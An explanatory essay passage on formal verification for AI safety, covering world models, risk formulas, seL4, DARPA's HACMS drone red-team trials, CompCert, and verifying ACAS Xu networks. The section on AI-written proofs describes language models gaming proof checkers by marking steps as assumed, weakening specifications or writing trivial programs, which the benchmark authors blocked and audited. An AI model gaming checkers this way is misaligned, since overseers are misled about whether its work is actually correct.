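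| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of basic physical laws | The equations follow from the physics of the body |
| 5 | No model, because the specification must hold in every possible world | The pump never delivers more than five units an hour |

A simulator on rung 1 might predict very well, but nobody could tell in advance where it would go wrong. On rung 3, a specialist could notice that the equations leave out exercise. Nobody has a rung-4 model of a human body. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson doubts that science can supply models and data accurate enough for strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. Rung 5 avoids this difficulty by excluding most outcomes from the guarantee. A rule that has to hold in every possible world can't cover blood sugar, because in some of those worlds a single unit of insulin is fatal.

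The specification levels run from 0, no specification, to 7, an ideal specification that captures everything people might want in any situation. At the lower levels, people judge what is harmful or a model trained on their ratings classifies it, and nobody can inspect the standard the model applies. At higher levels, the rules become explicit enough for people to read and audit. A pump doesn't need a specification close to the ideal, but a general-purpose AI system might need one that is much closer.

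The verifier ladder runs from 0, for no quantitative guarantee, to 10, for a formal proof. The levels in between are, in ascending order, increasingly thorough tests, statistical estimates with some proven relation to the true probability, and sound bounds.

An approach on rung 0 of even one ladder doesn't meet Definition 3.1. The usual way of making a chatbot safe, training it on people's ratings and then searching for bad behaviour, doesn't qualify because it involves no explicit world model and gives no quantitative guarantee. An approach can qualify without reaching the top rung of any ladder, so its verifier doesn't have to prove that the system is safe.

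### Estimates that converge on the truth

Asymptotic assurances are among the weaker ones that qualify. They come with a proof that an estimate approaches the true probability of violation, or that the system approaches compliance, as data or computation grows without limit. Such a proof does not bound the error after any particular amount of computation.

Suppose a verifier explores the states of a world model by a random walk, and harmful states make up 1% of the total probability. The walk will eventually spend 1% of its time in harmful states, so the estimate converges to the true value. But if the walk crosses from safe to harmful states only once in ten million steps on average, there is a 90% chance that it hasn't crossed after a million steps. The verifier would then estimate the probability of harmful states as zero when it is actually 1%. An asymptotic guarantee alone therefore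 can't establish that the probability of failure is as low as one in a million per year, roughly the target nuclear analysts set for large radioactive releases, let alone one in a billion.

Statistical methods do better when their error has a known limit after a finite number of samples. If engineers can simulate the world model, they can run the pump in it for three million independent years. If no violation occurs, the 3/T rule gives a 95% upper limit of one violation in a million years. Butler and Finelli found that such testing would take too long in real time, but a simulation can run faster. If a computer simulates a year in one second, three million years take five weeks. A limit of one in a billion per year would take a thousand such computers the same five weeks.

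Proof is therefore not the only way to support a claim that failure is very improbable relative to a world model, but it has two advantages over simulation. A simulation needs a probability for everything that can happen, so it can't cover nondeterminism, such as the choices of an opponent who looks for the system's weak point. Simulation also leaves some statistical doubt, here 5%, that the true failure rate is above the limit.

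However, a proof isn't always the stronger evidence. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), which sets out a framework for using AI in safety-critical engineering, compares a verifier that accepts only provably correct work with a statistical check that tolerates a small error rate. If both use the same formal statement of what the work must do, the verifier has the lower error rate, which is zero. If the statements differ, the error rates can't be compared in this way, and a proof of a narrow statement is not stronger than statistical evidence for a broad one. A patient may learn less from a proof that the insulin pump never exceeds five units an hour than from a good clinical trial in which few people had dangerously low blood sugar.

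### From the model to the world

A proof that the pump meets its specification in the world model leaves open how safe a real patient is. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this in a footnote. If the model is wrong with probability at most e at each step, the guarantee holds over n steps with probability at least

(1 − e)^n.

The errors don't have to be independent, as long as e limits the chance of an error at each step given no earlier error. For small e, the chance of losing the guarantee over n steps is about n times e. If the model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in any hour, it has a 0.9% chance of being wrong at some point in a year of 8,760 hours. To keep the yearly chance to one in a million, e has to be about 1.1 in 10 billion. Even a much looser target of one lapse in a thousand years would require e to be about one in nine million.

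Engineers who tried to establish such a value of e by comparing the model's predictions with reality would have the same problem as engineers testing the system itself. They would need about 26 billion hours, or three million years, without a relevant error. With ten thousand pumps running at once, this would take 300 years. The model is easier to check than the system in one way, because researchers can use evidence from before the pump existed, such as laboratory experiments and hospital records. But they then have to argue that this evidence applies to patients with pumps.

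The formula gives the probability that the guarantee holds, which is not quite the probability that nobody comes to harm. The model may misjudge the effect of a run, and the patient may still tolerate the dose. To estimate the risk of harm, an analyst also needs the chance that a model error leads to it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, provide a formula that includes this. They wrote about disasters such as a particle collider destroying the Earth, and argued that a calculated risk is only the risk on the assumption that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Applied to a proof, with p for the proven limit, m for the chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and h for the chance of harm if it is, their formula becomes

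probability of harm ≤ p × (1 − m) + h × m.

If the proven limit is one in a billion, the chance of model error is one in 1,000, and the chance of harm given an error is one in 100, the total is about one in 100,000, or 10,000 times the proven limit. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a harmful model error. If mathematicians improved the proven limit to one in a trillion, the total would fall by about a hundredth of one per cent. To bring the total down to about two in a billion without changing the other two original figures, engineers would have to reduce the chance of model error to one in ten million.

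One in 1,000 is not an especially pessimistic value for m. Ord and colleagues look at how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about six in 100,000, but a statistical model put it between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the true rate of serious error is presumably higher. Specialists would check the world model for a dangerous AI system more carefully than reviewers check most papers, but it would also contain many more assumptions.

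Ord and colleagues also discuss a safety argument for a collider at Brookhaven in the US, which put the risk of one kind of catastrophe below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error in each step would give a 0.3% chance that it contained a mistake. It did contain one, because it relied on the Earth's long survival under natural cosmic rays as evidence of safety, although people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. By the time Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark noticed this in 2005, the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected argument put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody could have known that before it was found.

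Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated probability is extremely low, almost any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument nearly always raises the estimate. This answers the possible objection that an unknown error might just as well make the system safer than the model predicts. In their example, allowing for flaws in a report raises its figure from one in a billion to one in a million. They also allow for flaws in their own correction. Even if there is a 90% chance that it is misguided, the figure is still about one in ten million.

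The analysis by Ord and colleagues also helps to show what a proof contributes. They divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. Studies suggest that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the times they give a drug, and Ord and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that risk analysts have a one-in-1,000 chance of a slip in each simple calculation. A proof certificate and a trusted checker remove nearly all of the risk of calculation errors, but they don't reduce the risk that the theory or the model is wrong. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of four to eight megatons, but the bomb yielded 15, mostly because of reactions in lithium-7 that their model had left out. A flawless proof based on that model would have confirmed the wrong prediction.

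The specification can fail too. Ord and colleagues have no separate term for this because everyone agrees that the destruction of the Earth is bad. Engineers distinguish verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"), as the *Singapore Consensus* defines them. A proof is a form of verification, so for an AI system, m has to include the chance that the specification permits something harmful.

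The value of h is the hardest to estimate, as Ord and colleagues acknowledge. One in 100 might be reasonable if model errors occurred at random, but an AI system that searches for the most effective plan the verifier will accept tends to find plans that depend on the model's mistakes. For example, if the model underestimates insulin's effect after exercise, a controller that aims for the lowest permitted blood sugar will choose doses that are too high then. The more thoroughly a system searches, the closer h may come to one.

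### What the replies to this problem achieve

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of the AI company Anthropic objected that the framework only moves the problem, because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent their time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate such doubts and offer several replies. Some of these reduce the probability of harm, while others mainly make it easier to see where that probability comes from.

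One reply is to put the uncertainty into the model. The pump's designers may not know when a patient will exercise, but they can include exercise as a random event, or keep several rival models and require the pump to be safe under all of them. This lowers the risk. If unplanned exercise accounted for nine-tenths of the chance of model error, including it would cut m from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, and h × m from one in 100,000 to one in a million. The proven limit p will probably rise, because the verifier has to deal with more dangerous situations, but the designers can see the increase and try to reduce it. The method can't help with a cause nobody has thought of, such as lithium-7 in 1954. If the designers attach probabilities to their rival models, those probabilities are also new assumptions.

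Designers can go further and over-approximate, by using a model that allows everything the real system can do and more. They might let a patient's sensitivity to insulin take any value up to four times the average, without assigning probabilities to those values. A proof then covers every patient in that range, however the sensitivity varies. Where there is a firm physical limit, such as the amount of insulin in the reservoir, over-approximation can almost eliminate one source of error. Otherwise, the assumption that the range includes every patient could be wrong.

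Over-approximation can also make a system less useful. To be safe for the most sensitive patient imaginable, the pump may have to deliver so little insulin that everyone else's blood sugar stays far too high. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* points out that a verifier that requires proof can be faultless and still reject most of the designs it receives. Some over-approximations are both sound and informative. The lift's model in the earlier example lets passengers press any button at any time, and the proof is still useful. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defence of the approach, was therefore too sweeping in calling it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both. But for a system that deals with people and institutions, nobody has yet shown how to choose a range wide enough to be sound and narrow enough to leave the system useful.

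Some guarantees need only a world model that assumes very little. Learning theorists can prove limits on a trained system's error rate that hold for any source of data, provided that the data in use come from the same source as the training data. That assumption fails whenever people start using the system differently or attack it.

Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens while the system runs. When the two differ too much, the monitor switches to a simpler, safer backup or to a mode in which people can turn the system off. The pump could compare predicted and measured blood sugar every five minutes and stop delivering insulin if they diverged. If the monitor and backup together prevented 99 of every 100 harms that model errors would otherwise cause, the earlier figure of one in 100,000 would fall to about one in ten million.

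The same commenter thought monitoring an excellent idea but "entirely pointless" for anyone who believed that they had a guarantee. But the guarantee depends on the model, and the monitor is meant for cases where the model is wrong. The arrangement resembles the two-channel designs that Littlewood and Rushby analysed and has similar weaknesses. If the monitor and the model rely on the same faulty glucose sensor, their outputs will agree even as the patient gets worse. A backup also can't prevent some harm because it happens too quickly or becomes visible too late. Insulin, for example, continues to act for hours after the pump has stopped.

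Engineers could support the figure of 99 in 100 by introducing errors on purpose and counting how many the monitor catches. If it caught about 300 in a row, that would be enough for 95% confidence. But they can introduce only the kinds of error they have thought of. The backup also needs its own safety argument. Stopping the pump is safe for a while, but a patient who goes too long without insulin becomes seriously ill. A monitor that is too sensitive will switch to the backup so often that patients learn to ignore it or turn it off.

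Detecting a difference is also easier than deciding what it means. In a 2026 post, the University of York gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated for certain weather and sensor conditions. When visibility gets worse, the vehicle has to recognise that it is leaving those conditions and work out whether it can still drive safely. That requires an explicit record of how the safety argument depends on each condition. A world model on rung 3 or above could provide this record, unlike a black-box simulator.

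Another reply is to make claims over a shorter period. A model that starts from a fresh blood-sugar reading will predict the next hour better than the next week, because errors grow as each prediction builds on the last. Short horizons therefore reduce e when the system can measure its surroundings again between predictions. Dividing a year into shorter claims doesn't by itself reduce the risk over that year. A pump with a one-in-a-million chance of model error in each hour still has a 0.9% chance over the year's 8,760 hours. Short-term claims can also miss slow harms. A pump that is safe in every hour could still damage a patient's health over ten years by keeping their blood sugar slightly too high.

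Finally, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every safety method rests on assumptions. Developers who rely on tests assume, often without saying so, that the system will behave in use as it did in testing. The point is fair, but stating an assumption doesn't reduce the probability of harm. It lets reviewers examine the assumption. A physiologist can test whether a patient's sensitivity ever exceeds four times the average, but nobody knows how to test the general claim that a system will keep behaving well. A written model would also help with Hatfield-Dodds's preferred method, working out the threats directly, because analysts could look for threats that the model leaves out.

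Together, the replies could make the total about 1,000 times smaller. In the example, putting known uncertainties into the model reduced h × m by a factor of ten, and monitoring might reduce it by a further factor of 100. With p still at one in a billion, the total would then be about one in 100 million, which is still about ten times the proven figure. These improvements depend on physiological data, tests of the monitor and judgement about unknown causes, none of which a proof can supply.

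### Proving properties of a network's own rules

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the other route, which starts from the AI system instead of its surroundings and proves properties of a trained network's decision rules. Developers would use interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, to write those rules as an ordinary program. Tegmark and Liu did this for the small network that learned to add binary numbers.

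The proof applies to the program, so it matters how closely the program matches the network. Developers could run the program instead of the network, so that the proof covers the system in use. If they kept the network, they would have to prove that the two always agree. Testing a million inputs and finding no differences would only show, with 95% confidence, that the two disagree on at most three in a million inputs like those tested. Extraction also becomes much harder as networks get larger. A program containing billions of unexplained numbers would be no easier to read than the network and might be no easier to verify.

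This route avoids a world model only as long as the safety rule is about outputs. Such a rule may be enough for some systems. A program that manages files, for example, might be acceptably safe if it provably never issues a command to delete one. For the insulin pump, an engineer could use an extracted program to prove that the pump never delivers more than five units an hour and always stops when the sensor shows low blood sugar. On hardware that works correctly, the chance of breaking either rule would be zero. But the chance that the patient's blood sugar falls dangerously low would still depend on the patient, and the engineer would need a world model to estimate it.

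## Verified software: what the proofs covered and where faults remained

An insulin pump's guarantee depends on a model of the human body, and nobody can write a complete one. An operating system or a compiler interacts mostly with a computer. People design computers to behave predictably and publish manuals that describe each instruction, so world models are most likely to be accurate for software. Since the late 2000s, researchers have proved several useful programs correct, and other researchers have attacked or tested some of them, so there is now a record of where the proofs held.

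### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so a single mistake in it can do any amount of damage. A microkernel is a kernel kept as small as possible. The microkernel seL4, developed in Australia, manages memory, passes messages between programs and checks that a program has permission for whatever it requests. Device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the original proof, reports that it verified 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code.

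Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) explain the proof in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*. They wrote an abstract specification, which states what the kernel does in response to each request, and a more detailed one, which states how. They proved that the C code does only what the detailed specification allows, and that the detailed specification allows only what the abstract one does. Programs can therefore make any request at any moment, and the kernel will still respond as the abstract specification requires. They did this part of the work in Isabelle/HOL, a program that helps people write proofs and checks every step.

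Later proofs extended the chain at both ends. At the top, Klein and colleagues proved that the abstract specification enforces access control, so a program can't change data without permission. They also proved that engineers can configure the kernel so that programs in separate compartments leak no information to one another. At the bottom, they proved that the machine code matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

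Proving the kernel correct took far more work than writing it. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) reports that the team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel, 11 proving it correct, and another nine on tools and methods for the proof. Eleven person-years for 7,500 lines is about three lines per working day. At that rate, a million lines would take nearly 1,500 person-years. By 2014, the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, which the team had to keep up to date whenever the kernel changed. The kernel is only slightly slower than a comparable unverified one, taking 227 processor cycles to pass a message instead of 206.

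The seL4 team lists its assumptions in *What the Proofs Assume*. The proofs take as correct about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel, and the hardware, including its caches. They also assume that no device other than the processor writes to memory directly, or that any device that does so behaves correctly. A customer who adds a network card with direct memory access therefore has to verify its driver as well, or the proof no longer applies. The team also warns that some properties are proved only for certain types of processor.

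The proof that secrets don't leak assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can travel. The team acknowledges that this assumption is false, because the model leaves out timing. A program might learn something about another program by measuring how long an operation takes. The theorem is still correct, but it covers only the channels in the model.

### Attacks on verified drones

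DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, tested this kind of software against attack in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The programme worked on several vehicles, including a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough to carry two pilots. A "red team" of professional security testers first spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code. The team found serious weaknesses in every vehicle and could take control of the quadcopter in flight.

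Researchers then rebuilt the software in three 18-month phases. In the first, they wrote about 80,000 lines of new code for the quadcopter using languages and tools that rule out common mistakes. They proved that the software never reads or writes memory it shouldn't, that it discards any message that is malformed or lacks the right credentials, and that every valid message that arrives eventually reaches the motor controller. Unlike the seL4 team, they didn't prove every line correct. The red team had another six weeks with full access to the source code and couldn't break in.

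In the harder second phase, the mission computers on the quadcopter and the helicopter now ran seL4 with two compartments, one for the critical software and one for an unverified Linux system that handled a camera. The red team started with administrator rights inside the Linux compartment, as if it had already broken in. It could not get out of the compartment or disturb the flight of either vehicle. In one test, it attacked while the quadcopter was flying and destroyed the camera software, but the quadcopter flew on normally.

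In the third phase, the researchers added a verified monitor that overrides the other software if the vehicle is about to leave a permitted area. In the final demonstration, malicious software could not make the helicopter leave its area, whether a disloyal maintenance worker loaded it or it came installed on a camera.

These results are impressive, but it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from proof. The original quadcopter had almost no security, and the researchers replaced most of its software and added checks on who was sending commands. A careful team might have stopped many of the same attacks without proving anything. The second phase is better evidence that proof helped, because the vehicles' safety then depended on the separation between compartments, which Klein and colleagues had proved. But the rules of the trials also suited the proofs, since the red team had no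 physical access to the vehicles and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Jamming the radio would have cut the quadcopter off from its operator without contradicting anything that had been proved.

### Where verified systems still failed

A fault in a verified system can lie in the specification, the model or the unverified surroundings. If the fault is in the specification, people have to change the rule they proved. If it is in the model, they have to correct their description of the computer, the network or the attacker. If it is in the surroundings, the description was reasonable, but some code or tool outside the proof didn't match it.

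CompCert, a compiler for C, has had faults in both its model and its surroundings. A compiler translates a program into machine instructions, so a mistake in the compiler can make a correct program do the wrong thing. Xavier Leroy, of the French research institute INRIA, proved that the instructions CompCert produces behave as the original program does. The compiler and its proof took three person-years. Fisher and colleagues suggest that CompCert took less work than seL4 partly because a compiler's correctness is easy to state and partly because CompCert works in more than ten separate steps, each with its own proof.

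In 2011, Xuejun Yang, John Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random programs. They found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert, according to Fisher and colleagues. Some of the CompCert bugs were in its front end, which reads the programmer's text and which the proof did not then cover. Others were in its model of the hardware. Every other compiler tested had bugs in its middle section, which rearranges a program to make it faster. CompCert's middle section was verified, and the testers found no bugs in it after about six years of processor time.

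The most detailed study of such faults is *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which examined three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. In distributed systems like these, several servers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent even if some servers crash or messages get lost. The researchers spent more than eight months looking for mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the servers coordinate, and found none, but they did find 16 faults elsewhere.

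Eleven of the 16 faults were in or around the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. Verdi, for example, cleared the old snapshot of its data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment destroyed both. Chapar accepted duplicate network packets and applied old updates again, which could overwrite newer data. The verified code relied on guarantees about storage and communication that the shim layer didn't provide. Nine of the 11 faults made servers crash or hang, even though these systems are meant to keep running when something fails.

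One of the 11 faults is better classified as a fault in the model. If a Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server ran out of stack memory and crashed when it tried to list the missing entries. The function responsible came from the verified code. It computed the right list, but the proof didn't cover how much memory this needed.

Two faults were in specifications. IronFleet's specification didn't require each request to take effect exactly once, although its code ensured this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the protection against duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. If the requests had been payments, the altered program could have charged a customer twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and that their definition of correctness didn't include this requirement. The other fault was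 in an example program for Chapar, where one check examined the wrong variable and so could never fail.

The last three faults were in IronFleet's verification tools, and two of them could make the tools accept an incorrect program. The tools also count as unverified surroundings, although they are used to check the proof and are not part of the running system. A proof certificate guards against some such mistakes, because a false report of success would lack a valid certificate.

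Sixteen faults in three prototypes are too few to show how common each kind is in general. But many of the known bugs in comparable unverified systems were in the protocols. IronFleet, which had the least unverified code of the three, had no faults in its shim layer.

Wi-Fi security provides a clearer example of a faulty model. The WPA2 standard uses a four-message exchange, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved the handshake secure, but in 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using, which weakened the encryption. The proof was still valid, but its model covered only how the two sides agreed on a key and left out when a device installs it, so it could not represent the attack.

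Hardware can also behave differently from the model used in a proof. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, describe row-hammer attacks, which change the contents of a memory cell without writing to it. Proofs about software usually assume that this can't happen. *BP* also discusses Spectre, an attack published in January 2018 that exploits work a processor does in advance and may later discard. A proof based on a model without that behaviour could have shown that code left no trace in parts of the processor's cache where it actually did.

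### Fewer kinds of fault, but no failure rate

The seL4 proofs rule out whole classes of programming error, such as buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the space set aside for its data. If the proofs' assumptions hold, the probability of such an error in the verified code is zero, even when an attacker chooses the inputs. This does not establish the probability that the kernel, or a vehicle that uses it, will fail. To estimate that, an analyst would also need the chance that each assumption is false, and would have to account for model error as in the insulin pump example.

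Engineers can measure some of those chances, such as how often cosmic rays corrupt a memory chip, and can reduce that rate with redundant hardware. A proof helps by removing design mistakes from the verified code. Aviation regulators have never found a way to count such mistakes, so removing them leaves more of the remaining risk in components whose failure rates can be measured. But nobody can measure in the same way the chance that 1,200 lines of start-up code contain a mistake, or that somebody will discover another attack like Spectre.

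The trials don't provide a useful number either. The red team failed against the quadcopter twice and the helicopter once. If these were three comparable trials and the observer began with no opinion, the (n + 1)/(n + 2) formula gives a four-in-five chance that the next attack would also fail, and so a one-in-five chance that it would succeed. For CompCert, six years of processor time without a bug gives an upper limit, by the 3/T rule, of one bug every two years of similar testing. Both figures are many orders of magnitude higher than one in a billion. People trust these systems more than these numbers justify because they also trust the proofs.

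Fisher and colleagues add that failure rates for safety-critical equipment are traditionally calculated as if failures were random and independent, an assumption that attackers violate here, as they do with language models.

Murray and van Oorschot suggest valuing a proof more modestly, as a way to concentrate the remaining doubt on its assumptions. People can then examine those assumptions instead of thousands of lines of verified code. Fonseca and colleagues' study of distributed systems supports this. They found most of the 16 faults in interface components that typically had only a few hundred lines, and built tests for those components that detect 13 of the 16. However, they designed the tests after finding those faults, so the result doesn't show how many new ones the tests would catch.

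The faults in CompCert and the three distributed systems are also relevant to Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel designs. They suggest that if the simple channel is a verified program, an assessor's estimate of its chance of being perfect should depend mostly on the specification and the connections to other software, and much less on the verified code.

### Proofs written by AI

The main practical objection to using proof widely has been the amount of work it takes, and AI is beginning to change that. In a later talk, Tegmark reported that AI systems could now write verified programs in 82% of test cases in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean, all programming languages with tools for checking proofs about code. In what Tegmark calls "vericoding", a person supplies a formal specification, and the AI system writes both the program and a proof that the program meets it.

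The numbers come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote. The team collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine language models on those that passed its quality checks, apart from one large set in Lean that it reported separately. A model normally had five attempts at each task and received the checker's error messages after each failure. The rates Tegmark quoted count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, and the best single model did considerably worse.

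| Language | Solved by at least one of nine models | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82.2% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the Verus verifier | 44.3% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 26.8% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

Combining the models' results fairly measures what users could achieve, because the checker rejects every invalid proof and one valid proof is enough. It measures progress less fairly. Tegmark also said that success at an easier task, proving that an existing program meets its specification, had risen from 68% to 96% in a year. The 68% was one model's score in June 2024, but the 96% again combines several models' results. The best single model had reached 89%, which is still a large improvement in little more than a year.

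Most of the tasks had solutions of under 100 lines. The nine models did much worse on arithmetic with very large numbers, together solving 48% of the tasks in Dafny and 5% in Rust. Later work has moved towards more realistic software. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) uses the same benchmark alongside Dalek Bench, in which an AI system has to complete or repair Lean proofs in an existing codebase. VeriStruct (2026) verified nearly all the functions in 11 Rust modules, including linked lists and hash maps. Another system, 3DGen, turned written descriptions of 20 standard network formats into verified programs that read data in those formats. These results are still far from a complete verified operating system, but machines may soon be able to do in hours parts of the work that took the seL4 team years.

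An AI system can also try to pass the checker without solving the problem. Proof languages let people mark a step as "assume this for now", and a model can use this to skip the proof. It can also try to weaken the specification until any program satisfies it. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks, then inspected a random sample of the successful solutions by hand. They found no further cheating, but about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. So about a quarter of the sampled programs had valid proofs of something other than what the benchmark's creators intended. The models sometimes wrote a trivial program when the specification was weak enough to allow one.

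### Who checks the specification

When a proof takes 11 person-years, the people who write it study the specification closely and are likely to notice many of its mistakes. If a machine produces the proof in minutes, perhaps nobody will study the specification that closely. Microsoft researcher Lahiri argues in *Intent Formalization* (2026) that the main difficulty then becomes turning what a person wants into a precise rule. One example is the request "remove duplicates." Given the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one person may want 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with both 2s removed. An AI system could write a program for either reading and prove it correct, but only the user knows which reading is right.

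Experts can miss even simple mistakes in a specification. GPT-4 wrote a Dafny specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists, and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong". But it never required the common elements to be in the result, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof of that program would pass any checker.

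An automated test found the mistake. The test starts with an example whose correct answer is known. For instance, given the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct answer is 2, 3. A good specification should accept this answer and reject altered ones, such as an empty list. Across a larger set of specifications, the test found three that reviewers had labelled wrongly and two that contradicted themselves because of copying errors. However, the test depends on the quality of its examples, and somebody has to decide what the correct answers are.

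Another approach is to ask the user to clarify ambiguous parts of the request. TiCoder generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which their outputs differ, and has the user pick the right output. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. This is a large gain from a few questions, but the study was small and the programs were short.

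Longer specifications are harder to check. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to prepare two lectures on it. Making the proof easier to produce would not have reduced that time. Evidence that a specification captures what people want still comes from examples, questions and careful reading. The final claim about a verified program therefore depends partly on the kinds of evidence that proof was supposed to replace.

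Most of the research Lahiri describes concerns small, self-contained functions whose correct output a user can recognise. He doubts that the methods extend easily to software that interacts with its surroundings, and asks what a specification would mean for "a machine learning pipeline".

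## Neural networks that keep aircraft apart

At least one machine-learning component has a specification that anyone can understand, because it must keep two aircraft from getting too close. ACAS Xu is the uncrewed-aircraft version of ACAS X, a new airborne collision avoidance system. It takes sensor readings about one nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises whether its own aircraft should turn. Prototype neural networks for this task have become one of the most popular tests for methods of proving properties of neural networks.

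### From a large table to 45 small networks

According to *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), the developers of ACAS Xu first used a table that lists the best advice for each combination of sensor readings. The table takes up more than two gigabytes, which may be too much for certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes.

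The system has seven inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. Its five possible outputs are "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed; a weak left or right turn, at 1.5 degrees per second; and a strong left or right turn, at 3 degrees per second.

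The designers allowed nine values for the vertical time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every possible output, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. Each network has 300 hidden nodes in six layers and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Engineers had earlier tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distances, angles and speeds vary continuously, so no number of simulations can cover every input to the networks.

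### How a solver covers every input

Each hidden node adds up weighted values from the layer before. It passes on the total if it is positive and zero otherwise, a function called a ReLU. Each node is therefore either on or off, and once the state of every node is fixed, the network reduces to a linear formula. Standard methods can then quickly check whether any input in a region breaks a given rule. But 300 nodes have about 10^90 combinations of states, too many to check one by one.

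A toy network shows how a solver can check a rule without trying every input. The network has one input, x, and two hidden nodes. One node receives x and the other receives −x. Each passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0, and the output is the sum of what they pass on. Suppose the rule is that the output never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver looks for an input that breaks the rule. It first calculates that neither node can pass on more than 1, so the output can't exceed 2. This limit is too loose to prove the rule because it ignores that both nodes can't pass on 1 at once. The solver therefore considers two cases. If x is 0 or more, the second node passes on 0 and the output is x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first node passes on 0 and the output is −x, which is also at most 1. The rule therefore holds for all of the infinitely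 many inputs between −1 and 1.

Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, is designed to split as rarely as possible. It starts with trial values that may contradict one another, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. Splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle the state of all the others. If the solver finds consistent values, they give an input that breaks the rule. If every case ends in a contradiction, the rule is proved.

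Katz and colleagues tested ten rules, some of them on many networks. These six give an idea of the results.

| Rule | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the output is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all | 8 hours |
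| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| If the intruder is far enough away, the output is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| If vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Not applicable |
| If vertical separation is large and the last output was a weak left turn, the output is the same again or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

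Across all ten rules, the solver produced 130 proofs and 36 violations in about ten days of computing, and gave no answer in five cases. Thirty-five of the violations concerned a single rule, that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. The networks broke it because they are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advice. Reviewers later decided this was acceptable, so the rule needed changing. The other violation was a real disagreement with the original table, which Katz and colleagues expected retraining to fix.

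### A turn that comes too late

All ten rules are about the networks' outputs, and none is about whether the aircraft collide. For example, the rule for an approaching intruder covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, with one aircraft flying at 980 feet per second or more and the other at 960 or more. The gap between them closes at over 1,900 feet per second, so they will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves an aircraft about 20 feet sideways. The networks are proven to output a turn command, but if the aircraft are at the same altitude, the turn can't keep them apart.

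In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) set out to prove whether the aircraft could have a near mid-air collision. They defined this as being less than 500 feet (about 150 metres) apart horizontally with no vertical separation. They joined the networks to a model of how aircraft move, forming a closed loop in which each turn changes the positions that the networks receive as inputs a second later.

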